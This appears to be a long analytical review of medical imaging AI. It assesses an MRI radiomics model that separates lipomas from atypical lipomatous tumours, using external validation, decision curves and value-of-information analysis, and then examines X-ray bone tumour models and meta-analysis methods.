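MRI brightness has no fixed scale, so the same tumour can produce different feature values on two machines. The development scans came from 41 scanners, which should make the model less sensitive to these differences. Two results suggest that scanners were not the main cause of the fall in AUC in the US. Volume requires only a correct outline, yet the AUC for volume alone fell by 0.15, more than the full model's 0.09. The clinician gave the outlines similar grades in all three test groups (p = 0.95).

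The pattern of errors also suggests that the lipomas in the American group were harder to classify, because only specificity changed. If a scanner difference had raised every tumour's score, the model would have flagged more ALTs as well as more lipomas. This may have happened to a different lipoma model, which Gitto, Interlenghi and colleagues (2023) describe in *MRI radiomics-based machine learning for classification of deep-seated lipoma and atypical lipomatous*. They trained it on 114 patients from two centres and tested it on 36 from a third. At the same threshold, sensitivity rose from 78% to 92% (11 of 12 ALTs) while specificity fell from 61% to 33% (8 of 24 lipomas). However, a scanner difference that affected lipomas more than ALTs could also explain the American result.

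Other evidence suggests that scanners do matter. In *Bayesian additive regression trees for machine learning to classify benign vs atypical* (2025), Godinez, Yuan and colleagues trained a new model on 423 patients from five North American hospitals. They adjusted the features with ComBat, which estimates how far each hospital's values are shifted and removes the shift. In cross-validation the AUC was 0.80 without the adjustment and 0.85 with it. A new hospital would first have to supply a batch of its own scans, because ComBat cannot estimate a shift from one patient.

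### What an interval leaves out

The model's AUC was 0.86 in the British data, with an interval of 0.80 to 0.92, but 0.74 in the US data, which is below that interval. The interval was calculated correctly, but it reflects only the chance in which patients were sampled, here from a single hospital. The British result alone therefore could not show that the AUC would very probably stay above 0.80 at hospitals that refer, test or scan patients differently.

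Testing 20,800 British patients would narrow the interval for the British AUC to about 0.854 to 0.866, but it would be just as poor a guide to the model's performance in the US. Measuring variation between hospitals requires more hospitals. After subtracting the variation expected from chance, the standard deviation of the true AUC is about 0.06 (derived), but with only three test groups, this estimate is very rough.

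Godinez and colleagues provide five more examples, because they trained on four hospitals and tested on the fifth, for each hospital in turn. The AUC was 0.78, 0.77 and 0.79 at three hospitals and 0.92 at the other two. This spread within North America is as large as the gap between the American and prospective groups in the Rotterdam study. An experienced radiologist reading the same scans scored 0.79, 0.83 and 0.84 at the first three hospitals and 0.97 at the other two. The model did best where the radiologist did, so much of the spread probably comes from differences between the patients. One of the two hospitals with an AUC of 0.92 had only 19 patients, seven of them with an ALT, so its figure is uncertain.

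A hospital that wants to measure the model's accuracy on its own patients would need about 49 lipomas to estimate a specificity of 85% to within 10 percentage points, and about 72 ALTs to estimate a sensitivity of 75% as closely. The Rotterdam trial found 23 ALTs in 18 months, so reaching 72 at that pace would take almost five years.

### Cross-validation against outside patients

The three test groups have a precision-weighted average AUC of 0.83 (derived), the same as the cross-validated figure from 2019. Repeating the search inside every split gave a realistic estimate of average performance. It could not have predicted that the AUC would range from 0.74 to 0.89 across the test groups, because all the 2019 patients came through one hospital.

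Scores on training patients are much less reliable. Gitto and colleagues' best model had an AUC of 1.00 on the patients used to fit it and 0.74 in cross-validation. *Preoperative contrast enhanced CT based deep learning radiomics* studied fatty tumours at the back of the abdomen and reports an AUC of 0.98 for 104 training patients and 0.86 for 63 outside patients.

Even careful cross-validation can produce a finding that later tests do not confirm. Vos and colleagues tried adding several other types of MRI image, and one, T2, raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.89. Spaanderman and colleagues could not reproduce the gain with updated software on the same 116 patients, and T2 gave no benefit in any test group. They suspect missing images were the cause, since only 76 of the 116 patients had a T2 scan and the software had to fill in the rest. Chance could also explain the original gain, because T2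 was the best of several additions tried.

The model's lead over radiologists shrank as well. Its AUC on the development patients was 0.83, compared with 0.75 for the more experienced of the two radiologists. On new patients, the same radiologist's AUC was 0.02 higher than the model's in the US, equal to it in the UK and 0.04 lower in the prospective group. Spaanderman and colleagues write that the model outperformed both radiologists in the prospective group, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.09 and 0.28).

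### The advantage over tumour volume

In the development group, volume alone did as well as the full model. The 17 tumours larger than 700 ml were all ALTs and the 21 smaller than 70 ml were all lipomas, so size was enough to classify a third of the cases. Among the 78 tumours in between, Vos and colleagues found an AUC of 0.69 for the imaging features, 0.64 for volume and 0.74 for age, sex and location.

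On new patients, the full model had a higher AUC than volume by 0.06 in the US (p < 0.01), 0.04 in the UK (p = 0.07) and 0.05 in the prospective group (p = 0.04). This gain is small but consistent, and means the model correctly ranks four to six more pairs of an ALT and a lipoma out of every 100. In the prospective group, it flagged 17 of the 23 ALTs, compared with 11 for volume, and cleared one more lipoma (derived). In the US, it flagged 12 more ALTs than volume but cleared four fewer lipomas.

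Most of the model's accuracy therefore comes from tumour volume, which a radiologist can estimate with a ruler. Volume is also an unstable clue, because every ALT starts small and its size at diagnosis depends on when the patient sees a doctor. *Diagnostic performance of MRI and histology in assessment of deep lipomatous tumours* (2019) found no ALT smaller than 5 cm among 248 patients at the Royal Marsden, the hospital that supplied the British scans. A model trained on such patients has little chance to learn what a small ALT looks like.

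In the same series, 48.4% of the fatty tumours in the leg were ALTs, compared with 13.5% elsewhere. Adding age, sex and location to the imaging features raised the AUC to 0.77 in the US, 0.87 in the UK and 0.92 in the prospective group. Neither Rotterdam paper reports a model that uses only volume, age, sex and location. That model would be the fairest comparison, and it might match the full one.

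### Work since 2024

Godinez and colleagues built a new model and did not test the Rotterdam one. They suggest that the Rotterdam model's AUC of 0.74 was lower than theirs because it had fewer training patients, 150 compared with 423. But it was trained on 116 Dutch patients, and the 150 were the American patients it was tested on. Their headline AUC of 0.85 comes from cross-validation with all the hospitals mixed together. At the left-out hospitals, the average AUC weighted by number of patients is 0.81 (derived), so the improvement over 0.74 is about 0.07 rather than 0.11. They also accepted pathology reports without requiring a gene test, so some of their lipomas may have been ALTs.

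Other researchers have gone back to reading scans by eye. In *Differentiation of Atypical Lipomatous Tumors from Lipomas*, Moran, Li Cai and colleagues (2025) had two radiologists assess MRI features in 79 patients, aiming to avoid some biopsies. In *Evaluation of Magnetic Resonance Imaging Features to Distinguish Lipomas from Atypical Lipomatous*, Abdullah Sani, Nor Asikin and colleagues (2026) write that the accuracy and reproducibility of MRI in routine practice are still debated.

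## Whether the lipoma model could spare patients a biopsy

The Rotterdam radiomics model classified 62 of the 86 prospective patients as having a lipoma. If doctors had relied on it alone, 56 people with a lipoma would have avoided a biopsy, and six with an atypical lipomatous tumour (ALT) would have gone undiagnosed (derived). Spaanderman, Hakkesteegt and colleagues (2024) suggest that doctors discuss skipping the biopsy only if the examination and scan already point strongly to a lipoma and the model also classifies the tumour as one. Either way, the model's value depends on how much worse it is to miss an ALT than to biopsy a lipoma.

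### The risk at which a biopsy is worth having

A doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one ALT, but no more, should biopsy only patients whose risk of ALT is above 10%. That 10% is the threshold probability, the risk at which having a biopsy and skipping it seem equally good. It reflects a preference and is separate from the score at which a tool flags a patient.

At a risk of exactly 10%, ten biopsies find one ALT and nine lipomas, and the doctor thinks this only just worthwhile. Nine needless biopsies therefore cancel out one ALT found, so each of them counts for 1/9. For a threshold probability p the weight is p/(1 − p), and for n patients

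net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p/(1 − p)

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare net benefit to the profit of an importer, who has to convert costs from euros into dollars before subtracting them from income. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven ALTs among 100 patients with no needless biopsies.

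The model needs a higher net benefit than either biopsying no one or biopsying everyone. Biopsying no one has a net benefit of 0. Of the 86 patients, 23 had an ALT and 63 had a lipoma. Biopsying everyone would find every ALT but also biopsy every lipoma, so at a threshold probability of 10% its net benefit is 23/86 − (63/86)/9 = 0.186. The model flagged 17 ALTs and seven lipomas, so its net benefit at the same threshold is 17/86 − (7/86)/9 = 0.189.

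Doctors and patients disagree about the right threshold probability, so in 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds, a graph called a decision curve. The table gives points on these curves for the Rotterdam patients, all calculated from the counts.

| Threshold probability | Most biopsies per ALT found | Model | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one |
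|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0.193 | 0.229 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.189 | 0.186 | 0 |
| 15% | about 7 | 0.183 | 0.138 | 0 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.177 | 0.084 | 0 |
| 30% | about 3 | 0.163 | −0.047 | 0 |

At a 5% threshold, biopsying everyone is clearly better than using the model. At 10%, the model's net benefit is higher by 0.0026. It spares 56 people a needless biopsy but misses six ALTs, which a doctor using that threshold counts as equal to 54 needless biopsies, so the net gain is equivalent to avoiding two among 86 patients. Vickers and Elkin also subtract a "test harm" for the trouble of using a tool. The model's advantage would disappear if a clinic thought that running it on 387 patients was too much work for a benefit equal to finding one ALT.

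### One cleared patient in ten has an ALT

The model does better than biopsying everyone at threshold probabilities above 9.7%, which is also the share of ALTs among the patients it cleared (6 of 62). The two numbers must match because both policies biopsy the 24 flagged patients and differ only over the other 62, for whom a biopsy is worthwhile only if their risk is above the threshold probability. A reader therefore needs only the share of cleared patients who have the disease to compare a yes-or-no tool with biopsying everyone.

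The exact 95% confidence interval for 6 of 62 is 4% to 20%. The true break-even point could therefore be as low as 4%, which would suit a doctor willing to do 25 biopsies to find one ALT, or as high as 20%, which would suit only a doctor who would do no more than five.

The results are much less favourable in the outside test groups. Among the patients the model cleared, 19 of 131 in the United Kingdom (15%) and 19 of 61 in the United States (31%) had an ALT (derived). At a threshold probability of 10%, biopsying everyone has a higher net benefit than using the model, at 0.295 against 0.263 in the British group and 0.452 against 0.356 in the American one. One reason is that ALTs were more common in both groups than in Rotterdam. If only a fifth of a clinic's patients had an ALT and the model kept its Rotterdam sensitivity and specificity, 6.8% of the patients it cleared would have one, and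 using the model would have the higher net benefit, at 0.138 against 0.111.

The model might do better with a different score threshold. The table above uses the single score threshold at which Spaanderman and colleagues report sensitivity and specificity. A full decision curve changes the score threshold with the threshold probability, flagging everyone whose predicted risk is at least 5%, then 10%, and so on. If the scores of ALTs and lipomas followed normal curves with equal spread, an AUC of 0.89 would allow a score threshold that flags 94% of ALTs and clears 57% of lipomas. Its net benefit would be 0.216 at a threshold probability of 10%. At 5%, the best score threshold would give a net benefit of 0.238, above the 0.229 for biopsying everyone.

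Those figures are a best case because they assume the predicted risks are accurate. Half of the patients in the training group had an ALT, compared with 27% of the prospective group, so the raw scores may well overstate the risk. The AUC would not show this. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. The AUC stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk is told it is 4% and turns down a biopsy he needs.

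Researchers also can't justify a tool by recommending the threshold probability at which it outperforms the alternatives, a mistake listed in *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis*. They have to set the threshold by weighing the harms of a biopsy against those of a missed tumour.

In the prospective group, the version that used only age, sex and tumour location and the more experienced radiologist both did about as well as the imaging model. At a threshold probability of 10%, they score 0.203 and 0.196 respectively (both derived). Both had a lower AUC than the imaging model but missed fewer ALTs, and at this threshold a missed ALT counts nine times as much as a false alarm. With only 23 ALTs, chance could easily explain all of these differences.

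### Should the best estimate decide?

The published interval for the model's sensitivity is 55% to 92%. If specificity and prevalence stay the same, the model's net benefit at a threshold probability of 10% ranges from 0.138 to 0.237 across that interval, compared with 0.186 for biopsying everyone. Using the model instead of biopsying everyone could therefore be equivalent to avoiding 46 unnecessary biopsies per 100 patients without missing any ALT, or to adding 43.

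Statisticians disagree about whether such a range should affect the choice. In *Decision curve analysis* (2023), Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues argue that it should not. They imagine a statistician who must take one of two buses to catch a train. One bus arrives on time in 70% of cases and the other in 67%, and the difference is far from significant (p = 0.6). The statistician should still take the first. A doctor is in the same position, because the patient will either have a biopsy or not.

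They also show that insisting on statistical significance before using a model would mean men go on having biopsies it could have spared them. In their invented study of 600 men, a prostate cancer model scores 0.1674 at a threshold probability of 10%, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying everyone. The difference is equivalent to nine fewer biopsies per 100 men. Showing that this advantage is statistically significant would take a study four or five times as large. At a threshold probability of 7.5% it would take about 12,000 men, and at 5% even 250,000 would probably not be enough.

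Kerr and colleagues, however, recommend reporting the uncertainty because policy makers "need some quantification" of it. Vickers and others had themselves written in 2008 that confidence intervals might help "where a well-accepted clinical practice would be changed". That applies to the lipoma model, because many sarcoma centres already biopsy these tumours. Unlike the bus passenger, who has no usual route to give up, a clinic that switched would have to install software, train staff and check the outlines, and could not easily undo the harm if switching was a mistake.

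The best estimate is also uncertain, because it favours the model over biopsying everyone only if the American and British patients are excluded, and whether to exclude them is a matter of judgement. Across all three test groups, the model flagged 131 of 175 ALTs and cleared 210 of 269 lipomas (derived). Those rates, applied to the Rotterdam mix of patients, give a net benefit of 0.182 at a threshold probability of 10%, slightly below the 0.186 for biopsying everyone.

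Vickers and colleagues still take some account of uncertainty. If a model has the highest net benefit but the interval includes substantial harm, they would use it now and collect more data. They suggest judging the need for those data by the probability that the model really is the best policy or by the value of information.

### What another study would be worth

Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, illustrate the calculation with a model that predicts death after a heart attack. In a sample of 500 patients, at a threshold probability of 2%, the model scored 0.0692 and treating everyone scored 0.0672. The researchers resampled the patients 10,000 times and treated each resample as a possible truth. The model was the best policy in 75.9% of resamples. In the rest, treating everyone was better, so a doctor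 who knew the truth would have switched. The gain from switching, counted as zero where no switch was needed, averaged 0.0005 across all 10,000 resamples.

That average is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI. With E for the average over the possible truths,

EVPI = E[max(0, NB of model, NB of treating all)] − max(0, E[NB of model], E[NB of treating all])

The first term is the net benefit for someone who always knows the best policy, and the second is the net benefit for someone who has to choose now. The United States has more than 800,000 heart attacks a year. Over that many decisions, an EVPI of 0.0005 means the uncertainty loses as much net benefit as 400 missed treatments or 19,600 needless ones.

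Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, point out that for a yes-or-no outcome the four counts of the two-by-two table contain all the information the method needs. The lipoma model's value of information can therefore be calculated from its published results. The figures below use the four Rotterdam counts (17, 6, 7 and 56 patients) and a prior that adds no imaginary patients.

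| Threshold probability | Best policy now | Chance that the model beats biopsying everyone | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Biopsy everyone | 8% | 0.0006 |
| 10% | Model | 58% | 0.011 |
| 15% | Model | 91% | 0.002 |

At a threshold probability of 10%, the model and biopsying everyone are almost equally likely to be the better choice. Perfect information about which is better would be worth 0.011 in net benefit per patient, about four times the model's lead. That is equivalent to finding about one more ALT per 100 patients, or doing about ten fewer unnecessary biopsies. Doctors who are sure that their threshold is 5% or 15% would gain much less from another study. Agreement on how bad it is to miss an ALT might therefore do more to settle the choice than data from new patients.

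A real study gives imperfect information. Its expected gain in net benefit, the expected value of sample information (EVSI), grows with the number of patients but never exceeds the EVPI. At a threshold probability of 10%, another 86 patients like those in Rotterdam would have an EVSI of about 0.007, two-thirds of the EVPI, and 300 patients would have an EVSI of about 0.009. Both calculations leave out differences between hospitals, so 86 patients from a new hospital would probably be more informative than 86 more from Rotterdam.

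### How bad it is to miss an ALT

Vickers and colleagues' guide also shows how to calculate a threshold probability from harms and benefits. If a drug prevents one heart attack in ten and causes a stroke in 1% of the people who take it, and a stroke is as bad as a heart attack, the drug's harm equals its benefit in people with a 10% risk of heart attack. For biopsy, the threshold is the risk of a serious complication divided by the harm that finding an ALT prevents.

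Serious complications seem to be rare at specialist centres. *Accuracy and Safety of Ultrasound-Guided Core Needle Biopsy of Soft Tissue Tumors* reports major ones in 0.8% of 392 patients, or three people (derived), far below the general figures of 15–20% that Hinterwimmer and colleagues cite. The biopsy gave a conclusive result in 88.5% of patients, so about one in nine had a biopsy without getting a clear answer.

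The benefit of finding an ALT is much harder to measure. Ching, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Routine MDM2 FISH Testing and Preoperative Biopsy Reduces Recurrence Rate*, followed 67 patients who had an ALT removed in Hong Kong. The tumour came back in 6 of the 37 who had a biopsy with a gene test before surgery (16%) and in 17 of the other 30 (57%). Surgeons who knew the diagnosis were more likely to remove the tumour with its capsule intact. If the whole 40-point difference were due to the biopsy, and a recurrence were as bad as a major complication, the threshold probability would be 0.8/40, or 2%. Biopsying everyone would then be the right policy at all three places where Spaanderman and colleagues tested the model.

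The 40 points are almost certainly an overestimate. In many of the recurrent cases, pathologists had first diagnosed a lipoma and ran the gene test on the original tumour only after it came back. An untested ALT that never came back would not have entered the series, which inflates the recurrence rate in the untested group. Even with this bias, the difference in recurrence-free survival was not significant. *Clinical Course and Dedifferentiation of Atypical Lipomatous Tumors* (Hakkesteegt, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found recurrences in only 15 of 147 patients (10%) in Toronto who had surgery at the start. A threshold probability of 10% would be right if a biopsy prevented eight recurrences per 100 ALTs, which is at least conceivable.

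An ALT also grows slowly. Hakkesteegt and colleagues describe 36 patients whose doctors monitored the tumour for at least a year before any surgery. Over a median of 26 months, doctors found a more dangerous cancer in three (8%, exact 95% confidence interval 2% to 22%). Two of the three had no biopsy at the start, so the cancer may already have been there. The third had a tumour that had come back after earlier surgery. None of the 36 had metastases or died of the disease. However, in an earlier Dutch series of 191 operated patients, summarised in *Mesenchymal Tumor Management*, five had metastases, three of them after the tumour had returned in a more aggressive form.

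Monitoring a known ALT is safer than missing one, but the difference in risk may be small. The Toronto clinic does not always schedule scans for patients who decline surgery for a first ALT. It tells them to come back if the tumour grows or causes symptoms. A patient wrongly cleared by the model could get the same advice, and would then mainly lose the chance to choose surgery early.

Missing other cancers would be more serious. The Rotterdam study left out patients who had them, but a clinic cannot do that before the diagnosis. *Can homogeneous, lipomatous tumors be primarily resected without biopsy?* describes a centre where surgeons removed 142 suspected lipomas and ALTs without a biopsy, based on MRI. One turned out to be a myxoid liposarcoma, a cancer that needed a second, larger operation. The model would change little at such a centre, because surgeons remove lipomas and ALTs the same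 way. Dossa and colleagues' guidance already lets doctors skip the biopsy for many superficial fatty tumours, and Spaanderman and colleagues warn that their model does worse on superficial tumours.

The calculation also assumes that a biopsy never misses an ALT. Ching and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 93.5% for the gene test, and allowing for that lowers the model's break-even point only from 9.7% to 9.1%.

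### Patients, doctors and the combined rule

A decision curve describes a group of patients who want different things. In Toronto, 32 of the 36 monitored patients eventually had surgery, 27 of them without any sign of a more dangerous tumour. Their reasons included discomfort, anxiety, appearance and sometimes the doctor's preference. Patients who never had surgery were harder to find in the records, so 32 of 36 overstates how many monitored patients have it. Someone very worried about cancer might want a biopsy at a risk of 2%, while someone who hates needles might wait until 20%. Such patients may also want to know how uncertain their risk estimate is. Riley, Martin and colleagues argued in the *BMJ* in 2025 that a prediction model's output should include the uncertainty of each person's risk, because it may affect decisions that doctors and patients make together.

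Net benefit also assumes that doctors follow the model. If they biopsied a random half of the cleared patients anyway, the net benefit would be halfway between that of following the model and that of biopsying everyone. Doctors might also trust a clearance too much and stop looking for signs that the model cannot detect.

Spaanderman and colleagues propose that patients skip the biopsy only if both the radiologist and the model consider the tumour a lipoma, which gives a different net benefit. If the model and the more experienced radiologist made their mistakes independently, this rule would miss about one of the 23 ALTs and spare 45 of the 63 lipomas. Its net benefit would be 0.23 at a threshold probability of 10%, compared with 0.186 for biopsying everyone. If the radiologist missed only ALTs that the model also missed, the rule would miss about five and its net benefit would be at most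 0.196. Assuming independence is optimistic, since both would probably mistake an ALT that looks like plain fat for a lipoma. The researchers have the individual readings, so they could publish the combined counts without recruiting more patients.

### Trials and approved products

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have tested whether doctors who use the lipoma model do fewer biopsies or miss more ALTs. The MINIMALIST trial supplied the 86 prospective patients, but it studies monitoring without surgery, including patients' preferences and quality of life. In May 2026 Hakkesteegt and colleagues were still awaiting the trial's findings. Spaanderman and colleagues themselves call for studies of the model's effect on decisions and its cost-effectiveness.

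There does not seem to be an approved product either. The 2025 review by Spaanderman and colleagues found none for these tumours on the US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI devices. The list has since grown to 1,614 entries in its September 2026 update, about three-quarters of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). No later report names a sarcoma product, but a fresh search of the entries would be stronger evidence, because published analyses such as the one covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* sort devices by regulatory pathway, review panel and manufacturer, and don't count them by tumour.

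A randomised trial could show within months whether the model reduces biopsies, but finding out what happens to patients with a missed ALT would take far longer. In *Adjuvant Radiation after Primary Resection of Atypical Lipomatous Tumors of the Extremity*, a study of 170 patients at two institutions, the median time to recurrence was 8.2 years.

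## Getting more patients: multi-centre X-ray studies and pooled analyses

Researchers can study more than a few dozen patients by testing a model at several hospitals or by pooling the results of published studies. Models that read X-rays are good for comparing these two approaches, because several teams have built similar ones.

### From 96 test patients to 1,867

*Development and evaluation of machine learning models based on X-ray radiomics* (von Schacky, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that separates malignant bone tumours from benign ones, developed using X-rays from 880 patients in Munich. It uses radiomics features and the patient's age, sex and tumour location. On 96 patients from Freiburg, it flagged 28 of 31 malignant tumours, a sensitivity of 90% (95% confidence interval 74% to 98%). On 133 Munich patients held back from training, it flagged 24 of 32. Models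 rarely improve at a new hospital, and this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.18 by Fisher's exact test, calculated from these counts).

The researchers had calculated that 80 test patients would be enough to detect a 7.5-point difference in accuracy between the model and a radiologist. That looks optimistic, because even a 15-point difference required about 104 pairs in the scenarios of Fagerland and colleagues.

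He and colleagues tested their 2020 model on 291 outside patients, using it to sort tumours into benign, intermediate (likely to recur or damage bone but unlikely to spread) and malignant. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a 2025 review, gives its accuracy as 73.4%, compared with 63.4% to 73.4% for five radiologists. Each of these percentages matches a whole number of the patients' 639 X-rays, but none matches a whole number of the 291 patients (derived). He and colleagues therefore seem to have scored X-rays instead of patients, although two views of one knee are not independent. The interval for the model's accuracy is 70% to 77% if every X-ray is treated as independent, and 68% to 78% if only patients are.

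*Medical image pretraining-based transfer learning for generalizable and robust diagnosis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had by far the largest test group. The team trained its model on 282 patients from one Chinese hospital and tested it on 1,867 patients from three other centres, whose X-rays are in the public BTXRD collection. The model flags non-benign tumours, including intermediate ones.

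| Test | Tumours to flag | Benign tumours | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Schacky and colleagues, Munich | 32 | 101 | 75% (57 to 89) | 82% (73 to 89) |
| von Schacky and colleagues, Freiburg | 31 | 65 | 90% (74 to 98) | 68% (55 to 79) |
| Li and colleagues, own hospital | 60 | 35 | 80% (68 to 89) | 71% (54 to 85) |
| Li and colleagues, three other centres | 435 | 1,432 | 57% (52 to 62) | 75% (73 to 77) |

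The extra patients made it clear that sensitivity had fallen, from 80% to 57%, because the two confidence intervals do not overlap. If the outside group had included only 31 non-benign tumours and the model had found 18 of them, the interval would have been 41% to 74%, and the fall might have been due to chance. The researchers had set the threshold using the training patients, so it was not tuned to the patients they tested.

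The larger group also made it possible to rank methods. Li and colleagues compared a network first trained on 1.35 million medical images with the same network first trained on everyday photographs. On the 95 patients from their own hospital, the AUCs were 0.785 and 0.723, with intervals that overlapped almost entirely. On the 1,867 outside patients, they were 0.738 and 0.669, a clear difference (p < 0.001). A radiomics model looked moderately useful on the 95 patients, with an AUC of 0.694, but was close to guessing on the outside patients, with an AUC of 0.518 (interval 0.487 to 0.548).

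### Using the model in general practice

The counts for Li and colleagues' best model do not back up their suggestions that it could help general practices sort patients and that its specificity supports the "confident dismissal of benign lesions". The model correctly classified 249 of the 435 non-benign tumours and 1,071 of the 1,432 benign ones (both counts are derived, and they reproduce the published accuracy and positive predictive value). Of the 1,257 tumours it classified as benign, 186, or about one in seven, were non-benign. Its accuracy was 70.7%, while calling every tumour benign would have scored 76.7%.

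The model's positive predictive value fell from 82.8% at the researchers' own hospital, where 63% of tumours were non-benign, to 40.8% at the other centres, where 23% of tumours were. It would fall much further in a service like the one in the English Midlands, where 2.5% of referrals had a primary malignant bone tumour. Among 1,000 such patients, the model would flag 14 of the 25 with such a tumour and 246 of the 975 without one.

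Li and colleagues also tested whether the model helps doctors, but with far fewer patients. Two radiologists read the 95 hospital cases and 100 of the outside cases, about 23 of which would have been non-benign (derived). On the outside cases, the model raised one radiologist's AUC by 0.020 and the other's by 0.060, but both intervals include zero.

### Tumour types and sites with few cases

The 31 malignant tumours in Freiburg were 11 chondrosarcomas, seven osteosarcomas, five Ewing sarcomas, four myelomas and four lymphomas. None was a chordoma, a cancer of the spine and skull base. The researchers do not say which three tumours the model missed. If all three were Ewing sarcomas, the model found only two of the five.

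Li and colleagues had 298 osteosarcomas, 93 giant cell tumours (intermediate tumours that destroy bone) and 44 non-benign tumours of all other types, including any Ewing sarcomas and chondrosarcomas. The model was wrong on 62.4% of the giant cell tumours, or 58 of 93 (derived). It had made no errors on this type at the researchers' own hospital, but that test probably included only about six cases, so the true error rate could have been as high as 39%.

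The paper describes the detection of osteosarcoma as robust, and the published figures allow a rough check. Of the 186 missed tumours, 58 were giant cell tumours, which leaves 128. At least 40% of the 44 other non-benign tumours seem to have been misclassified, so they account for 18 to 44 of the 128. The model therefore missed 84 to 110 of the 298 osteosarcomas, or 28% to 37% (all derived). A tool with that miss rate could not be used to send patients home.

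A large test can also show where a model fails. Among the smallest quarter of tumours, the model found 54 of 132 non-benign ones (41%, interval 33% to 49%), compared with 91 of 140 (65%, interval 57% to 72%) among the largest quarter. The Freiburg test would have had about eight malignant tumours in each quarter, too few to detect such a gap. An early warning would be most useful for small tumours.

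Some parts of the body are still nearly or completely untested. The outside group had 71 tumours of the pelvis and none of the spine. If the pelvic tumours were non-benign as often as the rest, about 17 of the 71 were non-benign. The only evidence on the spine comes from the researchers' own hospital, which had 11 spinal tumours across training and testing.

Studies that classify tumours by exact type often report a macro-average AUC, the mean of the AUCs for each type, all weighted equally. *Artificial Intelligence in Primary Malignant Bone Tumor Imaging* cites a multi-centre X-ray model by Xie and colleagues with macro-averages of 0.904 and 0.873. A type with five patients affects the average as much as one with 200, so a single unusual case in the smaller group can change the result.

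### The same tumours under two definitions

Ocak and Çatak's 3,746 X-rays seem to come from BTXRD too. They include 1,867 tumours. Ocak and Çatak count 342 of these as malignant, while Li and colleagues count 435 as non-benign, and the difference is the 93 giant cell tumours. Von Schacky and colleagues also class giant cell tumours as benign. If Li and colleagues had done the same, their model would have found 214 of 342 malignant tumours, raising its sensitivity from 57% to 63% (derived).

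Ocak and Çatak reached 96% accuracy by training and testing on X-rays from the same collection. They describe the 1,867 as X-rays, whereas Li and colleagues describe them as patients. If some patients have two views in the collection, the outside test has fewer than 1,867 patients and its confidence intervals are too narrow.

### Why a plain average of accuracies misleads

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies into one estimate. Averaging the studies' sensitivities and specificities separately can make a tool look worse than it is, because both measures depend on the threshold. Suppose three teams test the invented tool from the example of 100 patients, each at a different threshold. They report sensitivities of 95%, 90% and 70% and specificities of 70%, 90% and 97.5%. The averages are 85% and 86%, although the tool reaches 90% on both measures at the middle threshold.

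Li, Dong and Yuan (2023), in *The diagnostic value of machine learning*, pooled 31 papers on malignant bone tumours with a bivariate random-effects model, the usual remedy for this problem. The model has two levels. At the lower level, each study has its own true sensitivity and specificity, and its counts follow binomial distributions around them. At the upper level, the true values vary from study to study. The model converts each one to a logit,

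logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

which stretches the range from 0% to 100% over the whole number line. It then assumes that the pairs of logits follow a two-dimensional normal distribution. This distribution has a mean and a standard deviation for sensitivity, the same for specificity, and a correlation between them. The correlation is usually negative, because a team that picks a low threshold gets high sensitivity and low specificity. Converting the two means back to percentages gives the pooled results. For the three invented teams, averaging the logits gives a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 90%, close to the tool's performance at its middle threshold.

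The standard deviations are at least as useful to a hospital as the means. Li, Dong and Yuan found a pooled sensitivity of 83% in validation data, with an interval of 74% to 89%. That interval is for the average over all such studies, and the sensitivity at any one hospital could fall well outside it. If the figure came from 20 models, each tested on 30 malignant tumours, the width of the interval would imply a standard deviation of about 1.1 between the true sensitivities on the logit scale. The true sensitivity at a new hospital would then have a 95% chance of lying between 35% and 98%. The 20 and the 30 are invented, but similar numbers give similarly wide ranges. For convolutional networks, the most common type of model, even the interval for the average ran from 51% to 98%.

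Large variation between studies also limits how much a big study can add to a pooled estimate. If the standard deviation between studies is 1.1, the test on 435 non-benign tumours would get only about 1.3 times the weight of the test on 31, because it is still one study from one setting.

### What the pooled figures add up

Salehi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) also used a random-effects model in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Detection of Primary Malignant Bone Tumors*. Their abstract does not give the number of studies included.

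| Pooled group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI, internal validation | 84% (79 to 88) | 86% (81 to 90) |
| Clinicians, internal validation | 76% (64 to 85) | 64% (55 to 72) |
| AI, external validation | 84% (75 to 90) | 91% (83 to 96) |
| Clinicians, external validation | 85% (73 to 92) | 94% (89 to 97) |
| Clinicians with AI | 95% (86 to 98) | 57% (48 to 66) |

The clinicians' results depend on which studies supplied them. Their specificity is 64% in one row and 94% in the other. Clinicians did not train on one hospital's scans as a model does, so they have no reason to do much better on outside patients, and the cases, the readers or the definitions must have differed. Because of such differences, the last row does not show that AI help cuts clinicians' specificity from 94% to 57%. To measure that, the same clinicians would have to read the same scans with and without the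 tool, as Li and colleagues' two radiologists did.

Qiao, Eisfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Performance comparison and future perspectives of deep learning and classical machine learning*, reviewed 70 studies published between January 2019 and May 2025, all retrospective, with 53,149 cases in total. They judged the studies too different for a meta-analysis, so they averaged each measure, weighting by the number of cases. Zhang, Kang and Li (2026), in *Research progress of artificial intelligence in bone tumor imaging*, also decided against pooling.

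For deep learning, Qiao and colleagues' weighted averages were 84% for sensitivity and 88% for specificity, but individual sensitivities ranged from 34% to 100% and specificities from 32% to 100%. The studies they averaged include models that separate benign from malignant tumours, outline tumours on scans, predict survival or measure the response to chemotherapy, using X-rays, MRI, CT, tissue slides or clinical records. A doctor therefore cannot tell from the 84% average how often any one tool would find a cancer on an X-ray.

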